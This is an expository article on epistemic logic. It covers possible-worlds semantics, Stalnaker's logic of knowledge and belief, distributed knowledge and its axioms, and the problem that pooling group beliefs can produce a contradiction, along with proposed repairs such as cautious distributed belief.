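# Group knowledge and group belief in epistemic logic: distributed knowledge, super-introspection, weak monotonicity and consistency

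## Background: worlds, knowledge, belief and axioms

Epistemic logic deals with statements about what agents know and believe, such as "Ann knows that the door is locked" or "Bob believes that Ann knows it". An agent may be a person, a player in a game or a computer in a network. Medieval logicians worked out rules for such statements. The modern subject grew from work by G.H. von Wright and others around 1950, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) became its foundational text, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) recounts. In the 1980s and 1990s logicians, joined by computer scientists and economists, turned to systems with many agents.

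In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) work out which laws of knowledge and belief a group obeys when its members pool their evidence, given the laws that each member obeys. Their individual agents follow axioms that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 2006, which build on the standard possible-worlds framework.

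### Worlds and arrows

The formal language begins with atomic sentences p, q and so on, each standing for a plain fact. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if) combine them. Each agent a has two operators, K_a and B_a. For any formula φ, K_a φ reads "a knows that φ" and B_a φ reads "a believes that φ". Since φ may contain K or B, the language can express knowledge about knowledge, as in K_b K_a p, "b knows that a knows that p".

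To give these formulas truth values, logicians use possible worlds, which are alternative ways things might be. A Kripke model (after the logician Saul Kripke) consists of a set of worlds, a valuation that fixes which atoms are true at which worlds, and an accessibility relation R_a for each agent. The relation is easiest to picture as arrows. An arrow for a from world w to world v means that v is compatible with everything a knows at w. The rule for knowledge is then:

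K_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world that a's arrows reach from w.

The revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* illustrates the rule with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q "there is a dog in the yard", and suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears the clucking, so she considers two worlds possible. In w1, p and q are both true. In w2, the actual world, p is true and q is false. She cannot tell the two worlds apart, so arrows run both ways between them, and each world has an arrow to itself.

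With a single agent we can drop the subscript on K, so K¬Kq means "Zoe knows that she does not know that there is a dog". This formula is true at w2 if ¬Kq is true at both w1 and w2, the worlds that the arrows from w2 reach. The arrows from w1 reach the same two worlds. Since q is false at w2, Kq is false at both worlds, so ¬Kq is true at both and K¬Kq is true at w2. Kp is also true at w2, since there is a hen in both worlds.

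Belief works the same way with a second set of arrows, which lead to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes. With several agents, each has their own arrows, and a model may need two worlds that agree on every atomic fact. For example, let p be true at w1 and w2 and false at w3. Agent b cannot tell w1 from w2, and agent a cannot tell w2 from w3. At w1 both agents know p, but b does not know that a knows it, because b cannot rule out w2, where a cannot rule out w3. The standard operator for groups, distributed knowledge, uses only the arrows that all members share.

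However the arrows are arranged, this treatment of K implies that agents know all logical truths and everything that follows from what they know. This is because a logical truth is true at every world, and if φ and φ → ψ are true at every reachable world, so is ψ. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka noted in 1962 that a person may know p and fail to see that p entails q. In *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence*, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2022) openly accept the idealisation for their single-agent models of evidence, because the known repairs would complicate the semantics and the closure does no harm in many contexts. The same idealisation applies to everything built on those models, including models of groups.

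### Four axioms and the shape of the arrows

Each axiom here is a scheme, so Kφ → φ stands for every formula obtained by replacing φ with any formula. Four schemes matter most, and each corresponds to a property of the accessibility relation.

| Axiom | Formula | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (T) | Kφ → φ | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| Positive introspection (4) | Kφ → KKφ | Transitive: if arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, one leads from w to u |
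| Negative introspection (5) | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | Euclidean: if arrows lead from w to v and from w to u, one leads from v to u |
| Consistency of belief (D) | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Serial: every world has at least one outgoing arrow |

Positive and negative introspection have versions for belief too, with B in place of K throughout.

Each axiom is true throughout every model built on a given set of arrows if and only if the arrows have the corresponding property. Truth, Kφ → φ, is the simplest to check. Suppose every world has an arrow to itself. If Kφ is true at w, then φ is true at every world reachable from w, including w itself. Conversely, suppose some world w has no arrow to itself. If p is true everywhere except at w, then Kp is true at w but p is false there.

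The other cases are similar. If transitivity fails, there are arrows from w to v and from v to u but none from w to u. If p is false only at u, then Kp is true at w and false at v, so KKp is false at w. For negative introspection, suppose ¬Kφ is true at w. Then some arrow leads from w to a world u where φ is false. In a Euclidean relation, every world reachable from w also has an arrow to u, so ¬Kφ is true at all of them and K¬Kφ is true at w. Seriality rules out worlds with no outgoing belief arrows. At such a world there is nothing to check, so the agent counts as believing every formula, including contradictions.

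Logicians combine these axioms into named systems, all of which also contain the closure principles behind logical omniscience. S4 combines truth and positive introspection. An S4 agent knows only truths and knows that she knows them, but she may be ignorant of something without realising it. S5 adds negative introspection, so whenever the agent does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into cells. Zoe, for example, can tell cells apart but not the worlds inside one.

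S4.2 lies between the two. It adds to S4 the axiom ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, which excludes any situation in which it is possible, for all the agent knows, that she knows φ, and also possible that she knows ¬φ. The matching property is confluence, which means that if arrows lead from w to v and to u, some world is reachable from both v and u. KD45 is the usual logic of belief. It has consistency and both kinds of introspection, but it leaves out truth because people believe false things.

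Logicians and philosophers have long disagreed about which system suits knowledge. Nearly everyone accepts truth. Hintikka also accepted positive introspection, arguing that claiming to know φ commits one to standing by φ whatever one learns later. Timothy Williamson rejects it for knowledge that comes from slightly inexact observation, where every judgement needs a margin for error. More people reject negative introspection. Computer scientists and game theorists find it natural for agents who reason about their own information as fully as logic allows, and the standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi uses S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Hintikka rejected it because, together with truth, it makes the arrows symmetric. But a state in which Zoe has learned more is compatible with what she knows now, while her present state is not compatible with what she would know then.

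The textbook *Logic 2* reaches the same conclusion from ordinary knowledge of the external world. Suppose we know that we have hands. A world in which we are handless brains in vats is then incompatible with what we know, so no arrow leads to it from our world. But the deceived brain in that world cannot rule out the world with hands, so an arrow leads back.

### Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief

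In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and many philosophers tried to repair the definition by adding conditions. Gougeon, in *Basing Belief on Quasi-Factive Evidence*, places Stalnaker in a different tradition, which starts with knowledge and obtains belief by weakening it. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, combines the two in one system, where knowledge obeys S4 and five further axioms relate belief to knowledge. The full list of axioms, with the names that Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes use, is as follows.

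| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of knowledge (T) | Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true |
| Positive introspection of knowledge (KK) | Kφ → KKφ | She knows what she knows |
| Consistency of beliefs (CB) | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | She never believes both φ and ¬φ |
| Strong positive introspection (SPI) | Bφ → KBφ | She knows what she believes |
| Strong negative introspection (SNI) | ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ | She knows what she does not believe |
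| Knowledge implies belief (KB) | Kφ → Bφ | She believes what she knows |
| Full belief (FB) | Bφ → BKφ | What she believes, she believes she knows |

The usual closure principles for K complete the system.

The two strong introspection axioms assume that an agent has direct access to her beliefs, which are states of her own mind, but not to the truth, on which her knowledge also depends. Full belief is the axiom people most often object to. Someone may believe that the shop is open while admitting that she does not know it, which the axiom rules out. Stalnaker means belief in a strong sense, "subjective certainty". *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* compares it with what the logician Wolfgang Lenzen calls being convinced, and treats it as one concept of belief among several. That seems right, because the axiom describes conviction reasonably well but everyday opinion poorly.

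Given these axioms, belief turns out to be definable from knowledge:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ

In words, an agent believes φ exactly when, for all she knows, she knows φ. For the direction from left to right:

1. Assume Bφ. Full belief gives BKφ.
2. Consistency of beliefs, with Kφ in place of φ, gives ¬B¬Kφ.
3. Anything she knows she also believes, so if she does not believe ¬Kφ she does not know it either. Hence ¬K¬Kφ.

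For the other direction, start from the opposite assumption:

1. Assume ¬Bφ. Strong negative introspection gives K¬Bφ.
2. Since Kφ → Bφ is an axiom, ¬Bφ → ¬Kφ is a theorem, and she knows whatever follows from what she knows. Hence K¬Kφ.
3. So ¬Bφ implies K¬Kφ, and therefore ¬K¬Kφ implies Bφ.

Given this equivalence, substituting ¬K¬K for B in consistency of beliefs yields ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ, the extra axiom of S4.2. Conversely, starting from S4.2 and defining belief as ¬K¬K, one can derive all seven axioms in the table, so the two presentations have the same theorems. The theorems that mention only knowledge are exactly those of S4.2, and the theorems that mention only belief are exactly those of KD45. Strong positive introspection is redundant because it follows from the other axioms.

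A true belief need not be knowledge. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a model with three worlds, in which p is true at w1 and w3 and false at w2. Every world has an arrow to itself, and there are also arrows from w1 to w2, from w1 to w3 and from w2 to w3. At w3 the agent knows p, since w3 is the only world she can reach from there. World w3 is reachable from all three worlds, so ¬K¬Kp is true everywhere, and she believes p everywhere. Her belief is false at w2. At w1 it is true, but she does not know p, because she can reach w2, where p is false.

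Negative introspection also fails in the same model. At w2 she does not know p, since p is false there. But K¬Kp is false at w2, because she can reach w3, where she does know p. Stalnaker explains the failure without a model. Suppose an agent believes something false. She does not know it, since knowledge is true, but she is certain of it and so believes that she knows it. If she also knew that she did not know it, she would believe that too, and her beliefs would contradict each other. She therefore cannot discover by introspection that she lacks knowledge.

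Adding negative introspection to the system would make belief and knowledge equivalent. Suppose ¬Kφ. Then K¬Kφ by negative introspection, B¬Kφ because knowledge implies belief, and ¬BKφ by consistency. By contraposition, BKφ implies Kφ. Full belief gives the step from Bφ to BKφ, so Bφ implies Kφ. Kraus and Lehmann stated this collapse in 1986. In 1993 van der Hoek showed that dropping any one of the four principles (negative introspection of knowledge, consistency of belief, knowledge implies belief, and full belief) prevents it. Those who want S5 for knowledge must therefore take belief to be weaker than conviction or give up another principle. Stalnaker keeps belief as conviction and gives up negative introspection. Knowledge is then fallible in the sense that an agent can know φ without being able to tell this case from one in which she merely thinks she knows.

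Stalnaker accepts positive introspection only "provisionally". Dropping it from his seven axioms still leaves KD45 as the logic of belief, because the derivation of the equivalence never used it. But if it is dropped from the other presentation, which defines belief as ¬K¬K, the agent can believe p and believe q without believing p ∧ q. Suppose w1 has arrows to w2, where p is true and q false, and to w3, where q is true and p false. Both w2 and w3 have arrows to w4, where p and q are both true, and every world has an arrow to itself. Without transitivity, w1 need not have an arrow to w4. At w1 it is then possible, for all the agent knows, that she knows p, and possible that she knows q, but she does not know both at any world that w1 has an arrow to.

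*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) raises a more philosophical objection. It argues that Stalnaker's principles look plausible only because the reader slides between two senses of knowledge, one that depends on evidence the agent has and a weaker one that depends on available evidence she could come to have. It proposes a logic with separate operators for knowledge, knowability and belief. The objection doesn't affect the derivations above, which hold whatever K means, but it does affect how K should be read. Anyone who uses these axioms for a group should decide whether the group's knowledge is something its members have or something they could obtain.

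### What a completeness theorem buys

The word "logic" has so far referred both to a set of axioms and rules and to a class of models. The theorems are the formulas derivable from the axioms and rules. The valid formulas are those true at every world of every model in the class. An axiom system is sound for a class of models if all its theorems are valid, and complete if all valid formulas are theorems.

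Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness, since it only requires checking the axioms one by one. It lets us use a small model to show that a formula cannot be derived. The three-world model above satisfies all of Stalnaker's axioms, but at w1 the agent has a true belief that p without knowing p. So (φ ∧ Bφ) → Kφ cannot be derived from those axioms.

A completeness theorem shows that every law valid in a class of models follows from the axioms. Testing candidate laws one at a time cannot show this, because there may be another valid law that does not follow from those already found. Completeness also makes explicit what a choice of models commits one to. S5 is sound and complete for the models whose relations are equivalence relations, so anyone who thinks of knowledge as the inability to tell worlds apart is committed to exactly the S5 axioms, including negative introspection,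 and what follows from them.

The definition just given is weak completeness, which is also the sense the encyclopedia uses, as Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023) point out in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*. A logic is strongly complete if φ can be proved from a set of formulas Γ whenever φ is true at every world where all formulas of Γ are true. For a finite Γ, weak completeness already guarantees this, because the premises and φ can be combined into a single implication. The two can differ when Γ is infinite. For example, the premises "everyone knows p", "everyone knows that everyone knows p" and so on without end together imply that p is common knowledge, but no finite number of them does. A proof can use only finitely many premises, so a logic with an operator for common knowledge can be weakly complete but not strongly complete.

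A logic is decidable if some mechanical procedure can determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula is a theorem. Completeness does not guarantee decidability, but it often supplies half of the procedure. One program lists all proofs in order and stops if it finds a proof of the formula. A second lists all finite models of the right kind and stops if it finds one where the formula is false. If every non-theorem fails in some finite model, one of the two programs must stop. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes prove soundness, completeness and decidability for their logic of group knowledge and belief, in which Stalnaker's seven axioms apply to each agent and to the group of all agents.

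## Pooling what the members know: distributed knowledge

To extend epistemic logic to groups, we must first decide what the members pool. The oldest answer is what they know. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), a study of computer networks first published in 1984, introduced this idea into epistemic logic. On its definition, a group has distributed knowledge of φ if someone who knew everything the members know between them would know φ. For example, if Anne knows p and Bill knows that p implies q, they have distributed knowledge of q, even if neither of them knows q. Sociologists, economists and philosophers had discussed similar ideas under other names (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026, *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*).

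Halpern and Moses put distributed knowledge at the bottom of a scale of group knowledge. Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. Communication moves facts up the scale. In a deadlocked network, for example, every processor may be waiting for another while none knows that the whole system is stuck. That fact is distributed knowledge among the processors, and an algorithm that detects deadlocks lets some processor learn it.

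### Intersecting the arrows

In a Kripke model, the group's relation R_I is the intersection of its members' relations. It contains an arrow from w to v exactly when every member of I has that arrow. The rule for distributed knowledge is then:

D_I φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world that R_I reaches from w.

We intersect the relations because the group can rule out v if any one member can. Three worlds are enough to illustrate this with Anne (a) and Bill (b). Each agent's arrows run both ways, and every world also has an arrow to itself.

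| World | p | q | Anne cannot tell it from | Bill cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | true | w2 | w3 |
| w2 | true | false | w1 | no other world |
| w3 | false | false | no other world | w1 |

At w1 Anne knows p, since p is true at w1 and w2, but she does not know q, which is false at w2. Bill knows p → q, since p and q are both true at w1 and p is false at w3, but he does not know q, which is false at w3. The only arrow they share from w1 leads back to w1, so D_ab q is true at w1.

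In this model the two together can tell all three worlds apart, so they have distributed knowledge of every truth. The same can happen in much larger models. In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer cite a result by Lomuscio and Ryan about interpreted systems, a standard way of modelling networks of computers. In those systems, every φ is equivalent to distributed knowledge of φ among all agents. The group of all agents is therefore omniscient by construction, which is a strong assumption to make about people.

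### The axioms

Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, give the following axioms for members who satisfy S5.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | D_I(φ → ψ) → (D_I φ → D_I ψ) | The group draws all consequences of what it knows |
| Truth | D_I φ → φ | What the group knows is true |
| Negative introspection | ¬D_I φ → D_I ¬D_I φ | The group knows what it does not know |
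| Single members | K_i φ ↔ D_{i} φ | A group of one knows what its member knows |
| Group monotonicity | D_I φ → D_J φ, if I is part of J | Larger groups know at least as much |

Positive introspection follows from truth and negative introspection, so it needs no separate axiom. Together with the S5 axioms and rules for each member, this list is sound and complete. The completeness proof takes extra work because no formula can force the group's relation to be the full intersection.

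Group monotonicity is the axiom that connects groups to one another. It is valid because enlarging a group I to J can only remove arrows from the intersection, so if φ is true at every world that I can reach, it is true at every world that J can reach. Together with the axiom for single members, it yields K_i φ → D_J φ for every i in J, so whatever a member knows is distributed knowledge in the group. Pooling also cannot produce a contradiction. Because knowledge is true, the actual world has an arrow to itself for every member, and that arrow remains in the intersection.

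Van der Hoek and colleagues describe another way to state the same logic, closer to the example of Anne and Bill. They replace the axiom K_i φ → Dφ, where D stands for the whole group, with a rule. If (ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₘ) → φ is a theorem, then so is (K₁ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ Kₘψₘ) → Dφ. The rule follows from the axiom, because the axiom turns each K_iψ_i into Dψ_i, and D is closed under logical consequence. The axiom for member i follows from the rule when ψ_i is φ and every other ψ is a tautology.

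If members have positive but not negative introspection, the axiom D_I φ → D_I D_I φ replaces the negative introspection axiom. In *Logic of (Common or Distributed)\* Knowledge*, Shi (2025) proves completeness for both S4 and S5 in a richer language, where distributed and common knowledge can be combined in any order. This language can express, for instance, what is common knowledge between two teams once each team has pooled its information.

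### Which introspection the group inherits

The group has any introspective power that all its members share, because intersecting their relations preserves the properties that correspond to the axioms. Suppose each member's relation is transitive. If R_I has arrows from w to v and from v to u, then every member has both arrows, and so has an arrow from w to u. R_I therefore has that arrow too. The argument for the Euclidean property is the same, and reflexivity is immediate. If only some members have negative introspection, however, the group may lack it.

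Confluence, the property behind the extra axiom of S4.2, can be lost when the agents' relations are intersected. S4.2 is the logic of knowledge for Stalnaker's agents. Suppose there are five worlds, w, v, u, x and y, each with an arrow to itself. Both a and b have arrows from w to v and u. Agent a also has arrows from w, v and u to x, and b has arrows from w, v and u to y. Each relation is reflexive, transitive and confluent. But a and b share no arrow from v or u to x or y, so in the intersection w reaches both v and u, each of which reaches only itself. If p is true only at v, the pair has distributed knowledge of p at v and of ¬p at u. If we apply Stalnaker's equivalence to the group, so that it believes φ when ¬D¬Dφ is true, then at w it believes both p and ¬p. Distributed knowledge among Stalnaker's agents is guaranteed to satisfy S4 but not S4.2, so it cannot simply replace K in his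 logic.

Positive introspection for one member is enough for the group to know what that member knows:

1. Assume K_i φ. Positive introspection gives K_i K_i φ.
2. Monotonicity holds for every formula, so put K_i φ in place of φ. This gives K_i K_i φ → D_A K_i φ.
3. Hence K_i φ → D_A K_i φ.

No new axiom is needed, and the group itself need not be introspective. The same steps work for beliefs. Stalnaker's agents know what they believe, so B_i φ implies K_i B_i φ and therefore D_A B_i φ. For ignorance, the steps work only if the member has negative introspection, in which case ¬K_i φ implies D_A ¬K_i φ.

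### Before and after the members talk

Suppose b knows p and a does not, and a has negative introspection. By monotonicity the pair has distributed knowledge of p, and by the argument just given it has distributed knowledge that a does not know p. So D_ab(p ∧ ¬K_a p) is true. Yet a can never know "p, and I do not know p", since knowing the first half would make the second half false. Ågotnes and Wáng use this formula to correct a common description of distributed knowledge as what the members would know if they talked. The formula is true because both halves hold at every world the pair together cannot rule out, where K_a refers to what a knows in the original model, before any conversation. If a and b told an outsider everything, the outsider could know that p is true and that a did not know it.

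To describe the conversation itself, Ågotnes and Wáng add an operator for an event that they call resolution. Write Res_I φ for "φ is true after the members of I have shared all their information". Resolution replaces the relation of each member of I by R_I and leaves everyone else's relation unchanged. It models a meeting in a closed room. Outsiders see who goes in, and this is common knowledge, but they do not learn what the members tell each other. The central laws are:

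- Res_I p ↔ p, for atomic p
- Res_I ¬φ ↔ ¬Res_I φ, and Res_I(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (Res_I φ ∧ Res_I ψ)
- Res_I K_i φ ↔ D_I Res_I φ, if i is in I
- Res_I K_i φ ↔ K_i Res_I φ, if i is not in I

For a plain fact p, the third law reduces to Res_I K_i p ↔ D_I p, so after the meeting the members know exactly those plain facts that were distributed knowledge before it. The same laws show why the troublesome formula behaves differently. Res_ab K_a(p ∧ ¬K_a p) is equivalent to D_ab Res_ab(p ∧ ¬K_a p), and then to D_ab(p ∧ ¬D_ab p), which is never true because it implies both D_ab p and ¬D_ab p. The paper also calls the shorter formula Res_ab(p ∧ ¬K_a p) inconsistent. This appears to be a slip, since the paper's own laws reduce it to p ∧ ¬D_ab p, which is true whenever p is true but not distributed knowledge between a and b.

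Similar laws for D make it possible to remove Res from any formula without common knowledge, which gives a complete logic. With common knowledge in the language, Ågotnes and Wáng need a further rule. When all agents resolve their knowledge together, whatever is then distributed knowledge among them is also common knowledge. The order of meetings matters. If a meets b and b then meets c, a has not learned what c knew, so the result differs from a single meeting of all three.

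The laws also depend on outsiders noticing the meeting. In the version by Balbiani and colleagues, outsiders may not notice it. Suppose Cath knows at the start that Anne knows p and that Bill knows p → q. If she sees the two share their knowledge, she knows that both now know q. If she does not notice, she still considers it possible that Anne does not know q. Anne and Bill cannot be sure whom the other has met since. Truth then depends on both the world and the history of meetings, and each agent observes only the meetings she attended. The laws that reduce knowledge after a meeting to distributed knowledge before it are no longer valid.

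### Knowledge that no conversation can reach

Resolution changes the arrows directly and does not model what the members would say to each other. Van der Hoek and colleagues examine whether the members could get the same result by exchanging sentences of the formal language. Their principle of full communication requires that whenever Dφ is true at a world, φ follows logically from the formulas that at least one member knows there. The principle has to be applied world by world because the members' contributions can vary. For instance, "a knows p or b knows p" implies Dp, but the member who knows p may be a at one world and b at another.

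The principle fails even in S5. The original counterexample has six worlds, but Mark Ryan pointed out that two of them are unnecessary. In the remaining four, q is true at x1 and x2 and false at z1 and z2. The worlds x1 and x2 agree on all atoms, as do z1 and z2.

| Agent | Worlds the agent cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| a | x1 and z1; x2 and z2 |
| b | x1 and z2; x2 and z1 |

At x1, the only world that both agents consider possible is x1 itself, so D_ab q is true. Swapping x1 with x2 and z1 with z2 leaves the model unchanged, so z1 and z2 satisfy exactly the same formulas. At x1, a knows whatever is true at both x1 and z1, and b knows whatever is true at both x1 and z2, so they know exactly the same formulas. Neither agent knows q, and neither can tell the other any formula that the other doesn't already know.

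This cannot happen in a finite model where any two worlds differ on at least one formula. In such a model, every set of worlds has a formula that is true at exactly those worlds. Let X be the set of worlds that a considers possible and b rules out, and let χ be the formula for X. Then b knows ¬χ. If D_ab φ is true, φ holds at every world outside X that a considers possible, so a knows ¬χ → φ. Once b says ¬χ, a can infer φ. The argument extends to any number of members.

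Van der Hoek and colleagues doubt that group knowledge is of any use if the members cannot make it explicit. Ågotnes and Wáng accept this gap between what a group knows and what its members can express. They assume that if one agent can tell two worlds apart, some mechanism lets the others do so too, whether or not the formal language can express the difference. The disagreement is largely about what the model is for. If a can show b a photograph, the intersection of their relations is the right measure of their joint information, even if no formula describes what distinguishes that photograph from others. But if they can only exchange messages in a fixed language, the intersection overstates what they can learn.

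### Members who introspect to different degrees

Intersection can also understate what a group can learn. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi 2026) gives an example with two states, ω1 and ω2. Carol can never tell them apart. Bob knows at ω1 that the state is ω1, but at ω2 he considers both possible. Intersecting their relations gives Bob's relation again, so at ω2 the pair does not know which state it is in. But Carol has negative introspection and Bob does not. If at ω2 she learns everything about what Bob knows, including that he does not know the state is ω1, she can infer that it is ω2. She can then tell him, so both can learn the state in either case.

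Crescenzi therefore defines distributed knowledge as the outcome of a conversation. In each round, all members disclose what they know at every possible state, then revise their knowledge as far as their introspection allows. Members may have full introspection, only positive introspection, or neither. Equally introspective members can reach different conclusions, depending on whether they combine the reports before or after reasoning about them. These differences give seven types of reasoner.

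The main theorem has two cases. Often one member can draw every inference the others can, so they need only report to her. Otherwise there are two members, one with positive and one with full introspection, who can each draw inferences the other can't, and the group may need two rounds.

An example with three agents and four states shows how. Agent 1 knows "ω3 or ω4" only at ω3. Agent 2, who has positive introspection, reflects on this report first and concludes that the state must be ω3 whenever agent 1 knows "ω3 or ω4". Agent 3, who has full introspection, combines all the reports first. They narrow the state to "ω3 or ω4" at both ω3 and ω4, so she cannot yet tell the two apart. In the second round she hears agent 2's conclusion, infers that the state is ω4 whenever agent 2 does not know that it is ω3, and can then identify every state. Under intersection, ω3 and ω4 would remain indistinguishable.

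When every member's knowledge satisfies S5, all seven types reach the intersection. Crescenzi's findings therefore don't affect the classical case, but they seem to count against using the intersection for Stalnaker's agents, who lack negative introspection. Bob is such an agent, since his relation is reflexive, transitive and confluent. On Stalnaker's reading, however, Bob at ω2 is mistaken, not just slow to draw conclusions. For all he knows, he knows ω1, which means that he believes ω1 and believes that he knows it. If asked at ω2 what he knows, he would sincerely answer "ω1", as he would at ω1, so Carol could infer nothing from the answer. To make her inference, she would need to learn what Bob actually knows, and he cannot tell her, because he cannot distinguish knowing ω1 from wrongly thinking that he does.

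### Comparing groups

*Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets 2025) adds to the language a formula I ⪯ J, which means that group I knows at least as much as group J. It is true at w when, from w, R_J reaches every world that R_I reaches. Group monotonicity follows from two of the axioms: J ⪯ I whenever I is part of J, and J ⪯ I → (D_I φ → D_J φ).

In an example from Baltag and Smets, a box holds a penny and a quarter. Agent a learns whether the penny is heads or tails, b learns the same about the quarter, and c learns whether the two coins match. Everyone knows that the coins are not both tails. If the penny is tails and the quarter is heads, a can work out the state of both coins, while b and c each have two possibilities left. So a knows more than b and more than c, although b and c together know as much as a. In the group of a and b, b adds nothing to what a knows, and Baltag and Smets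 call such a member an "epistemic free-rider". But b does not know that a knows more, because b considers it possible that both coins are heads, and in that case neither a nor b knows as much as the other.

For S5 members, a group I that knows at least as much as J also knows that it does, so I ⪯ J → D_I(I ⪯ J) is valid. Suppose I ⪯ J is true at s, and let R_I lead from s to w and from w to t. By transitivity, R_I also leads from s to t. Since I ⪯ J is true at s, R_J leads from s to both w and t, and because R_J is Euclidean, it leads from w to t. Hence I ⪯ J is true at w. J may not know that I ⪯ J, for example if I has copied all of J's data without leaving a trace.

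Without negative introspection, a group that knows at least as much as another can be unaware of this too. Baltag and Smets show this with a four-world model, but the two-state example with Carol and Bob is enough. At ω2 both consider both states possible, so Carol knows at least as much as Bob. But at ω1, which she considers possible, Bob knows more than she does, so she does not know that she knows at least as much as him. Baltag and Smets give a complete set of axioms for comparisons between groups in S5 but leave the problem open for S4.

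## Pooling what the members believe: contradiction and its repairs

Pooled belief, unlike pooled knowledge, can be contradictory. Beliefs can be false, so an agent's belief arrows need not lead back to the actual world. Intersecting the agents' belief arrows, as we do for knowledge, may therefore leave no arrows.

Pooling consistent beliefs can produce a contradiction, as a model with two worlds shows. Let p be true at w1 and false at w2. From both worlds, agent a's only belief arrow leads to w1 and agent b's only belief arrow leads to w2. Each relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, so both agents satisfy KD45. At both worlds, a believes p and b believes ¬p. Let D_I φ stand for distributed belief, defined by the same rule as distributed knowledge. Since a and b share no arrow, D_ab φ is vacuously true at both worlds for every φ, including p ∧ ¬p.

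The axiom that fails is consistency, D_I φ → ¬D_I ¬φ. The group still draws all consequences of its beliefs, and it keeps positive and negative introspection and group monotonicity, just as distributed knowledge does. Adding consistency back as an axiom would not help:

1. Suppose B_a p and B_b ¬p.
2. Group monotonicity gives D_ab p and D_ab ¬p.
3. Consistency for the group turns D_ab p into ¬D_ab ¬p, which contradicts step 2.

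The enlarged system would prove that no two agents ever hold opposite beliefs.

Stalnaker's agents have KD45 beliefs, so the problem affects them too. Suppose both agents have a knowledge arrow from each world to itself, a also has one from w2 to w1, and b also has one from w1 to w2. Defining belief as ¬K¬K then produces the belief arrows above. At w1, a knows p and b mistakenly believes ¬p. Pooling their knowledge gives them distributed knowledge of p, but pooling their beliefs gives a contradiction.

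### A complete logic for distributed belief

In *Group Belief*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2020) checked which properties of individual belief carry over to the standard notions of group belief. They found the following for KD45 members.

| Notion | φ must be true at every world reached by | Consistency | Positive introspection | Negative introspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone believes φ | some member's arrow | kept | lost | lost |
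| Common belief | a chain of members' arrows | kept | kept | lost |
| Distributed belief | an arrow that all members share | lost | kept | kept |

Common belief fails negative introspection when one member wrongly thinks the others agree. Suppose a's only arrow from s goes to t and b's only arrow goes to u, while at t and u each agent's only arrow loops back to the same world. Let p be true at t and false at u. At s, p is not common belief, because b believes ¬p. But a believes that p is common belief, because it is at t. So it is not common belief that p is not common belief. Since none of the three notions satisfies KD45, Ågotnes and Wáng conclude in *Group Belief* that what logicians call group belief is most often not belief.

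Some logicians had already allowed for the loss of consistency. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* assumes that each agent's beliefs are consistent but that the beliefs of several agents together may not be. However, the 1995 hardcover edition of *Reasoning about Knowledge*, the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, included consistency among the axioms for distributed belief, which made the system unsound. It also stated, without a proof, that the system was complete. The 2003 paperback appears to correct the axioms but still gives no proof of completeness.

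Ågotnes and Wáng prove that their system is sound and strongly complete for KD45 members. It has the KD45 axioms for each member, and closure and the two introspection axioms for each group. Its axioms for single-member groups and group monotonicity are the same as those for distributed knowledge.

The proof faces the same obstacle as the one for knowledge, since no formula can force a group's relation to be the full intersection. It begins with pseudo-models, in which each group has a relation of its own. A larger group's relation must lie inside that of every group it contains, but it may be smaller than the intersection of the members' relations. Standard methods show that the axioms are complete for pseudo-models. Two steps then turn a pseudo-model into a genuine model:

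1. Unravelling replaces each world with the different paths of labelled arrows that lead to it. Afterwards, at most one route connects any two worlds.
2. Folding discards the separate group relations. Agent a's new relation combines a's own arrows with those of every group that includes a, and adds whatever arrows transitivity and the Euclidean property require.

Only one route connects any two worlds, so agents a and b can share an arrow between those worlds only if every label on the route includes both agents. Every arrow in the intersection is therefore justified by the pair's old relation, and every formula keeps its truth value.

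### Setting aside part of the group

The derivation above used three assumptions: that the group believes whatever its members believe, that it can combine two beliefs into one, and that it never believes a contradiction. If members may disagree, no notion of group belief satisfies all three. Standard distributed belief drops the last assumption, while Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2022) drop the first in *Cautious Distributed Belief*.

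A subgroup is consistent at a world if its members share at least one arrow from there. A consistent subgroup is maximally consistent if adding anyone else from the group would leave no shared arrow. The group has cautious distributed belief in φ if every maximally consistent subgroup has distributed belief in φ. In the two-world case, the maximally consistent subgroups are a alone and b alone. One believes p and the other believes ¬p, so the group suspends judgement on p. It would do the same if ten members believed p and one believed ¬p, because the definition doesn't depend on how many members hold each belief.

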